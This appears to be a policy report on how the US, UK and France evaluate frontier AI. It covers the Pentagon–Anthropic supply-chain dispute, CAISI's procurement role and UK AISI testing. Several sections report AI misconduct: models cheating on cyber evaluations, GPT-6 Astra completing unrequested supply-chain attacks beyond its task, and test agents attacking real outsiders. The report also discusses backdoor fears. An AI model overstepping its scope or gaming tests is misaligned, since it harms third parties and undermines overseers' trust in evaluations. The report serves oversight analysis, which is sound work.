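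Apollo does this kind of testing, so it stands to gain if agencies decide they need it. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, that no test can prove a model reliable, and that scheming by the models of 2025 might not have posed an imminent danger. Its list also leaves out more ordinary failures. A supply officer is more likely to be harmed by a model that misreads a fuel table than by one that schemes against him, so a test for a mission would also need to cover accuracy, hijacking by outsiders and performance on a bad connection.

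### Wren passes the wrong test

Suppose the benefits agency tests Wren on 500 old disability claims. Examiners check the summaries and find that 485 (97%) are accurate. The other 15 contain mistakes that an examiner would notice on opening the file. Employees will use Wren on a platform that records what they type and gives Wren no internet access. The agency reasonably decides to buy Wren.

CAISI then tests the same model with its safeguards reduced and gives it tools for attacking computers. Wren breaks into a simulated hospital network in four out of ten attempts. The agency's test did not reveal this ability, because none of the 500 claims required Wren to break into anything. If the developer advertised Wren as tested and approved by the US government, customers might conclude that the government considered it safe to release.

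A good safety result can also mislead users. Suppose CAISI had instead found that Wren was very bad at hacking and couldn't help anyone design a weapon. That would be a good reason not to worry about its release. But an army medical team might hear that the government had found Wren safe, and start using it to convert drug doses from foreign packaging. If Wren gets doses wrong as often as summaries, a team that converts 200 doses a week will get about six wrong. Unlike the claims examiners, who can open the file and check, a medic with a patient in front of him may not have time. Wren's limited technical ability, which reassured the safety testers, may even be the reason it makes these mistakes.

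Some results carry over, such as how well Wren resists hijacking. But the benefits agency and the medical team each still need to know which version of the model the testers used and what it could access.

### One small staff for both jobs

Keeping the two kinds of testing entirely apart would be wasteful, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and most agencies could not hire them. CAISI's staff have learned how much a prompt can change a score, how to estimate uncertainty and how to catch a model cheating. A benefits agency needs all of this knowledge to judge a seller's claims. GSA expected the agreement to save money and stop agencies from duplicating each other's work. That is plausible when dozens of agencies are considering the same few models.

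CAISI could also benefit by seeing how models behave in daily use, which laboratory tests can only imitate. Purchasing gives the government some leverage too, because a company that hopes for a large contract has a reason to cooperate with government testers.

GSA said the project's goal was to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". The number of agencies that have adopted a model will be easier to count than the harms that a safety test prevented, so CAISI's superiors may come to value its work for buyers more than its safety testing. It would also be awkward for the centre to publish an alarming report about a model that whole departments had bought in reliance on CAISI's methods.

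Developers that let CAISI test unreleased models in confidence may also show it less if they suspect that the same office is advising one of their biggest customers. When GSA and NIST announced the agreement, neither described any barrier between the two kinds of work. GSA's clause could create a different problem if GSA asked CAISI for a benchmark of "unsolicited ideological content", because a measurement laboratory would have to define a political term for the administration that controls its budget request.

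There is no public evidence that the agreement has changed any safety finding. CAISI published favourable findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs six weeks after announcing the agreement. This is only mildly reassuring, because few federal agencies were likely to buy a Chinese model anyway. A harder test would be if CAISI found a serious danger in a model already on USAi.

On balance, the agreement looks worth having if CAISI works only on methods and publishes them, while GSA runs the tests and takes responsibility for the scores. The case is much weaker if CAISI's staff do the testing for buyers. The centre's budget is small, so it can't do much of that without taking staff off other work. For example, if a developer offers an unreleased model for two weeks of safety testing while GSA is waiting for results on three models it wants to add to USAi, someone has to decide which job comes first.

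## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The General Services Administration can stop agencies from using a model it has bought, but the Pentagon can also declare a model's developer a danger to national security, as it did with Anthropic in March 2026 after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, but it was also responsible for the security of its own systems and decided whether Anthropic threatened them. By late November, one court had struck down the decision and another had upheld a parallel one.

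### The contract and the two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. That July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had also received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

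Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026, those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

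Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

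The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then wrote a memo on the risk dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4.

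### Who may limit what the military does

The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide lawful military policy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither has much say over who runs Anthropic. Michael also had a practical worry. He said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions, and no commander would want to depend on that call. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it, but an officer could reasonably wonder whether it would object to the next operation.

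Anthropic replied that it wasn't asking for a say in operations. It said it knew how its models behaved and failed, and it didn't think Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

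The limit on autonomous warfare rests largely on a claim about performance, which the Pentagon's testers could check at least in part. No test could settle the dispute over surveillance, because it is about what the law ought to allow. A promise to obey the law wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the law is out of date.

Anthropic seems free to insist on conditions when it sells a tool, and the Pentagon can decline to buy if it dislikes them. If that had been the whole disagreement, it would have ended with a cancelled contract. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but objected to what it did beyond that.

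### A four-page risk assessment

Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic gave it new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. According to Judge Lin, the Pentagon's records contained no explanation, even in general terms, of how Anthropic could do any of this.

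Anthropic gave unchallenged evidence that once it has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change by itself either. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

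The Pentagon therefore already had a way to test for the faults Michael described, but it didn't discuss in its records why that testing would be inadequate. It later audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions and didn't claim to have found any.

In court, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic and that a future model might contain a hidden fault. Any developer, including those the Pentagon kept, could train a model to misbehave only in rare conditions that testers might miss.

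There is no public sign that anyone consulted CAISI, though someone may have done so informally. The formal recommendation to Hegseth refers to consultation with officials "within DoW", the Department of War, and the law required no other consultation. CAISI's staff could not have judged for Hegseth whether Anthropic was trustworthy, but they could easily have told him whether a developer can switch off a model running on somebody else's computers. CAISI's official tasks even included looking for backdoors, though only in adversaries' models.

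Michael was a poor choice to assess the risk because he had been negotiating the contract. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael drew on the negotiations in his memo, writing that the risk had grown during them, partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

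Judge Lin considered both the email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The threat is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about who makes it. Claude could be essential and Anthropic still a risk. The email is harder to reconcile with that fear, because better contract terms would not stop a saboteur.

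### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Disputed words in the definition of risk | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" |
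| Early order | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by two votes to one |
| In late November 2026 | Struck down | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Lin's March injunction also suspended Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The section 4713 designation remained, and A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes it as the broader of the two designations. At first it was unclear whether the injunction covered it too, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that lawyers could read the injunction either way.

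The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic, however, expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it about them.

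In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, because the company learned the grounds for the designation only after it sued. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, which don't include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

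A month later the D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the legal test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case because section 4713 didn't require a bad motive. It also rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation was retaliation.

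Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law covered "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two limits on the Pentagon were only contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce remotely. But the majority had a point about the technology, because the company does train its models to decline some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. A soldier might get a similar refusal at a worse moment, and might not know in advance which requests would cause it.

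The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" as meaning "arrange, operate, or control". Every large developer controls its models in that sense, and all 31 public models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested refused some of the veterans' questions. On this reading, a defence secretary could probably designate any of their makers. The secretary would then be choosing among them for some other reason, and it would be hard to show that the reason was a bad one.

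On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had said by early October that it no longer used them.

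### The agencies that kept working with Anthropic

The civilian agencies quickly obeyed Trump's February order. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its testing platform for federal employees, and the Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access within days. The nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, which may have covered the agency's safety tests of Claude.

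Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, less than two weeks after Judge Lin suspended the ban. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. At about the same time, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to use it.

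The agencies were free to do this once the ban was suspended, so they weren't defying the president. The NSA's case is odd because the agency is part of the Pentagon, which was still defending the designation in court. By June, Anthropic engineers were reportedly working at the NSA too.

The most obvious explanation is that the government never really thought Anthropic was dangerous, but the NSA may instead have judged the risk acceptable for its own purposes. An agency that uses a model to find software flaws can check each flaw and supervise visiting engineers, whereas a unit in combat may have no time to check anything. But if the risk depends that much on the use, the Pentagon could have barred Claude from some work and kept it for the rest. Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and Judge Lin found no evidence that he had.

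### The summer suspension of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, with both lawsuits pending, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released that month. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 was for selected users and had some safeguards lifted. The suspension lasted about 18 or 19 days.

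Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad and, in some cases, before it shares the technology with foreigners inside the US. A company that sells a model online can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, which may be why the models went offline altogether. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so Anthropic would have found this decision harder to challenge than the designation.

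CAISI had apparently tested the model shortly beforehand, but Transformer reported that its findings had little effect on the outcome. CAISI published no assessment of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although one could have helped justify the decision. The two share a model, so the danger of releasing Fable 5 depended largely on whether its safeguards would hold, and CAISI routinely tests safeguards. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5, so the case for suspending it had to rest on something else, such as who the approved users were. Without published results, outsiders can't check which concern led to the suspension or why it ended. Anthropic may have fixed a fault, officials may have decided the fault was never serious, or one side may have prevailed in a White House disagreement.

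### How far the two episodes support each other

The evidence that the suspension was a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is circumstantial. The Commerce Department made the decision under a different law, and Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, not Commerce's. That same summer OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, also restricted GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, who were evidently worried about more than one company's models. However, the government imposed Anthropic's restriction, while OpenAI's came out of talks, and Anthropic may have had fewer allies in the government because it was suing it.

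The case against mixing the roles is stronger in the Pentagon's dispute. Even if Michael and Hegseth sincerely feared sabotage, Michael was assessing a company he was bargaining with, and he got a basic fact about its technology wrong. Nobody whose job was to check him appears to have done so. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a letter, but it didn't see the memo until it had sued. The government abandoned the claim only in litigation, months after agencies and contractors had begun to act on the order.

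An independent tester might have caught that mistake. But it could not have settled whether the military should accept a supplier's limits, and Hegseth might have designated Anthropic anyway. CAISI's involvement apparently made little difference to the summer suspension, which is a reason not to expect too much from such a tester.

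## The UK AI Security Institute and its security partners

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more money than its American counterpart and is closer to the head of government, but it too sees unreleased models only if their developers agree. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model from the institute, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back others until American officials had tested them.

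### A new home in the Cabinet Office

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up the department. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet published on July 22, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published two days later, places it more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses an AI Taskforce meant to use AI to transform public services and raise growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and also speaks for the institute.

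DSIT had also both promoted and tested AI, so combining the two roles is not new. But the institute's findings, and any complaints about them, can now reach the prime minister more directly. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Burnham had also separated AI security from cyber policy for the first time by moving cyber policy to the culture department. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make coordination harder.

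The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, according to AP's comparison with the American centre. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, two days after organisations around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Staff numbers are less certain. UK AISI had more than 30 researchers in its technical team by May 2024, and Transformer estimated in July 2026 that it had more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

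The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it some, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach makes sense for a product with a definite use, such as software that reads X-rays, but it doesn't help much with the institute's speciality, general models that nobody has started using yet.

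### What the new name changed

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's 2023 founding document for the institute, listed biased advice from chatbots as a potential harm, along with cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the loss of human control. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT, announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would have a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

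Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he was mostly right. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* noted that crime and security had already been part of the job. Since the renaming, the institute has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and why they flatter them, none of which is obviously about security. It has also kept studying how people might lose control of AI, which Kyle named among the institute's concerns in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Four months after that speech, the US Commerce Department left models acting on their own out of its centre's new list of tasks.

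The institute's decision to stop prioritising bias matters more for anyone deciding whether to use a model. A benefits office, for example, would want to know whether a model treats similar claimants differently. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN, for *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), that it was "simply incorrect" to leave bias and transparency out of the task of making AI safe. Kyle replied that the institute's staff are scientists and shouldn't decide what counts as bias. His point has some merit, as the American argument over "unsolicited ideological content" shows, but a tester can measure whether a model gives two groups different answers without deciding which differences are unfair.

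### What the security agencies contribute

Official documents name three main partners.

| Partner | Parent body | Work with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Supplies expertise on cyberattacks; works with the institute on using AI for defence and on how to report flaws in models' safeguards |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Ministry of Defence | Helps assess the risks of frontier models |
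| Home Office, the interior ministry | None; it is a department itself | Conducts joint research with the criminal misuse team |

The institute runs the tests it publishes. DSIT said less about who leads the work with Dstl, the only part of the defence ministry it named as a partner. People also move between the institute and other parts of government. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director before Henry de Zoete, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to UK AISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

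The British government has said little publicly about who receives classified results. The institute says it informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information about AI security, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. In the United States, Biden's 2024 memorandum required each agency to send its results to the civilian institute within 30 days. Britain seems to have no such public rule, so it is unclear whether the civilian testers would learn what GCHQ or Dstl had found in their own tests.

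GCHQ, like the NSA, both protects its own country's networks and breaks into foreign ones. The NSA's director decides which models the American order covers, but in Britain a civilian institute publishes the evaluations and GCHQ's defensive arm advises. GCHQ therefore has less opportunity to set a threshold to suit itself. GCHQ could still use the institute's findings, and there is no public evidence on whether it does.

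### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on simulated networks

In the spring of 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble real ones. A model gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works through many steps by itself. The institute counts an attempt as a full success only if the model reaches the end.

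One of the institute's simulations, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in about three of ten, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a news brief whose writers had not yet checked the figures against the institute's own report. No frontier model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations.

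Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Kimi K3's one success in ten, on what appears to be the same company network, is consistent with a rate of up to about 45%. Mythos Preview is probably the better attacker, but with so few attempts, these two results alone can't establish by how much.

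The score also depends on how much computation the tester allows. The institute found that raising its usual limits changed what models could do and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A criminal with a large budget might therefore get more out of a model than a tester who allows little computation. But a well-run company would have active defenders, which Kimi K3 did not face.

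Models also make testing difficult by cheating. In all of its cyber capability evaluations, the institute found models trying to get the hidden answer in ways that broke the rules of the task. For its published capability results, staff read transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not raised the scores. UK AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in those results.

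In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By May 2026 the institute had found that the doubling was speeding up and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends.

### GPT-6 Astra goes beyond its task

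In its September 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the institute instead examined whether the model would stay within the limits of a task when it had the skill to exceed them. In simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim trusts, such as software downloaded from a supplier.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber work, and all the targets were simulated.

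In Astra's system card, OpenAI had described the model as better aligned than Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both findings can be true. Most of a company's coding tasks probably offer little reason to attack anybody, while the institute's simulations involved hacking from the start. The 29.2% figure also includes only completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from Astra being more skilful rather than more willing, and Sol may have tried and failed more often. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to overstep less than Sol in a test like this, when in fact it completed such attacks more than four times as often. This is a good argument for having a tester that doesn't work for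 the developer.

### An accident in the institute's own test

The institute had reason to study this behaviour because AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken actions against real people and organisations, as it disclosed in August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed two of them to its own model, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5 if both counts used the same method.

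The institute was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had connected the agents to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them explicitly what they were allowed to do on the open internet. OpenAI says the institute identified this as a possible cause.

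UK AISI called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation. The evaluation was not very well controlled, since it reached outsiders' computers. To its credit, the institute disclosed the accident, described changes to its security on October 1 and published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on October 23.

The institute was also investigating itself. It has to judge how much of the blame belongs to the models, their developers and its own staff, so an outside investigator would be useful. In the October Budget, the government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

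### What it publishes and what it keeps back

The institute has published far more about named American models than the US centre has. Besides the evaluations above, it has written about several versions of Claude, including an unreleased one, and about OpenAI's o1. It has also released much of its testing software for others to use. Its regular Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models and avoids policy recommendations. DSIT said in its summary of the first edition that every system tested could be jailbroken and that protection varied across companies, but it did not name the companies with the weakest protection.

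The government doesn't routinely say which models the institute is testing. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He made an exception in October, when he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon in an announcement.

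Some findings need to stay private for a while. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs time to fix it before criminals read about it. That doesn't justify letting a company withhold a plain score.

Ministers describe the testing agreements as voluntary, but it isn't clear to outsiders whether any developer can block or delay publication. Even without a veto, a developer has some influence because it can refuse access to its next model. The institute doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model like Kimi K3. By late October 2026 the institute's list of publications included no separate evaluation of a Google model, although the institute had been given early access to Gemini 3. Google may have objected, or the institute may have found nothing worth publishing or preferred to spend its time on other work. The Astra report suggests that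 developers' influence is limited, since the institute published an embarrassing result within a month of the model's release.

Politicians also influence what the institute publishes. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute published the letter at his request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The public benefited, but a prime minister could presumably also ask the institute to stay silent, as White House officials asked the American centre to do.

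### Losing and regaining access in September

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. De Zoete wrote to a Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

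Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Astra must have passed its American review early, because the institute tested it before its public release.

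Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that White House officials wanted to go first because a government that learns its systems are vulnerable to a new model will want to repair them before more people, even allies, get the model. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the US and UK couldn't test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024.

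On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before their release. He credited talks with American officials and a gathering of developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the minister said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any deal could be, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

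### Who buys AI for the British state

The Government Commercial Agency, part of the Cabinet Office, runs the main shared routes through which public bodies buy AI. By May 2026 its purchasing system for AI gave them access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to an official letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). The institute has shown no public sign of advising on particular purchases, whereas CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration do so.

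Since July, however, the institute has been in the same part of government as the buyers and the taskforce that promotes adoption. The government also wants developers' help with its own defences. In two pilots, officials used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in government systems, Narayan said in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In April, the security minister asked leading AI companies to build cyber defences with the state, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

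None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding. But if it discovered that a model already guarding government networks was prone to attacking outsiders, the news would reach the same minister who had advertised the pilots. Publishing that finding would take more courage than publishing the one about Astra did.

### Parliament and the missing AI bill

In July 2026, the Commons business committee asked the institute for a meeting. It received no confirmation for almost two months, and the date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete on September 7 that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee later called the institute to give evidence on October 13, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’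 from AI*. When an opposition leader asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld Anthropic model, he replied only in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the party had not introduced a bill by December 2025. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained about this and proposed making the institute the regulator. On September 14, 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, which would mean abandoning the approach Clark had defended. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber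 defences against AI threats*. The bill Burnham promoted in November concerns the cyber defences of essential services. He was still asking AI companies to cooperate with the institute, and the standards the institute was preparing for them were voluntary.

Critics of this approach object that an institute can't press companies whose goodwill it depends on. The institute's letter to Burnham supports this objection. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the letter said that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. The institute also relied on developers' internal figures for much of its evidence.

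The objection can be overstated. Refusing the institute can bring public scrutiny. Within nine days of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, newspapers had reported it and MPs had raised it in the Commons. Developers' safeguards have also improved while the institute has been testing them. In its first trends report, the institute found that the time its staff needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though the developers might have made that improvement without its help.

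A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force the White House to release a model to British testers, and a company might launch later in Britain than elsewhere. The law would also have to cover internal use as well as release. The institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before the public sees them, and may never sell some of them.

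## France and the European Union: two other arrangements

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. Britain has no such law. However, the EU leaves military and national security uses to its 27 member states. France evaluates AI through INESIA, a network of state bodies. The office that coordinates French national security helps steer it.

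### Who steers INESIA

The French government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on January 31, 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* describes the institute's mission as bringing together existing specialist bodies.

Two offices steer INESIA, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*. One is the Directorate General for Enterprise, the part of the economy ministry that supports French business. The other is the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. The secretariat's head told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that its two main missions were to coordinate ministries' work on defence and national security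 and to oversee the agencies that depend on it. One of those agencies is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. The chair of another Assemblée nationale hearing recalled that France created ANSSI in 2009 under the secretariat's authority. The secretariat therefore helps direct INESIA and also oversees one of its four members.

| Member | What it is | Work on evaluating AI |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Cybersecurity agency | Leads SEPIA, a project on testing the security of AI products |
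| Inria | Research institute for computer science | Takes part in SEPIA; has its own €13.5 million research programme |
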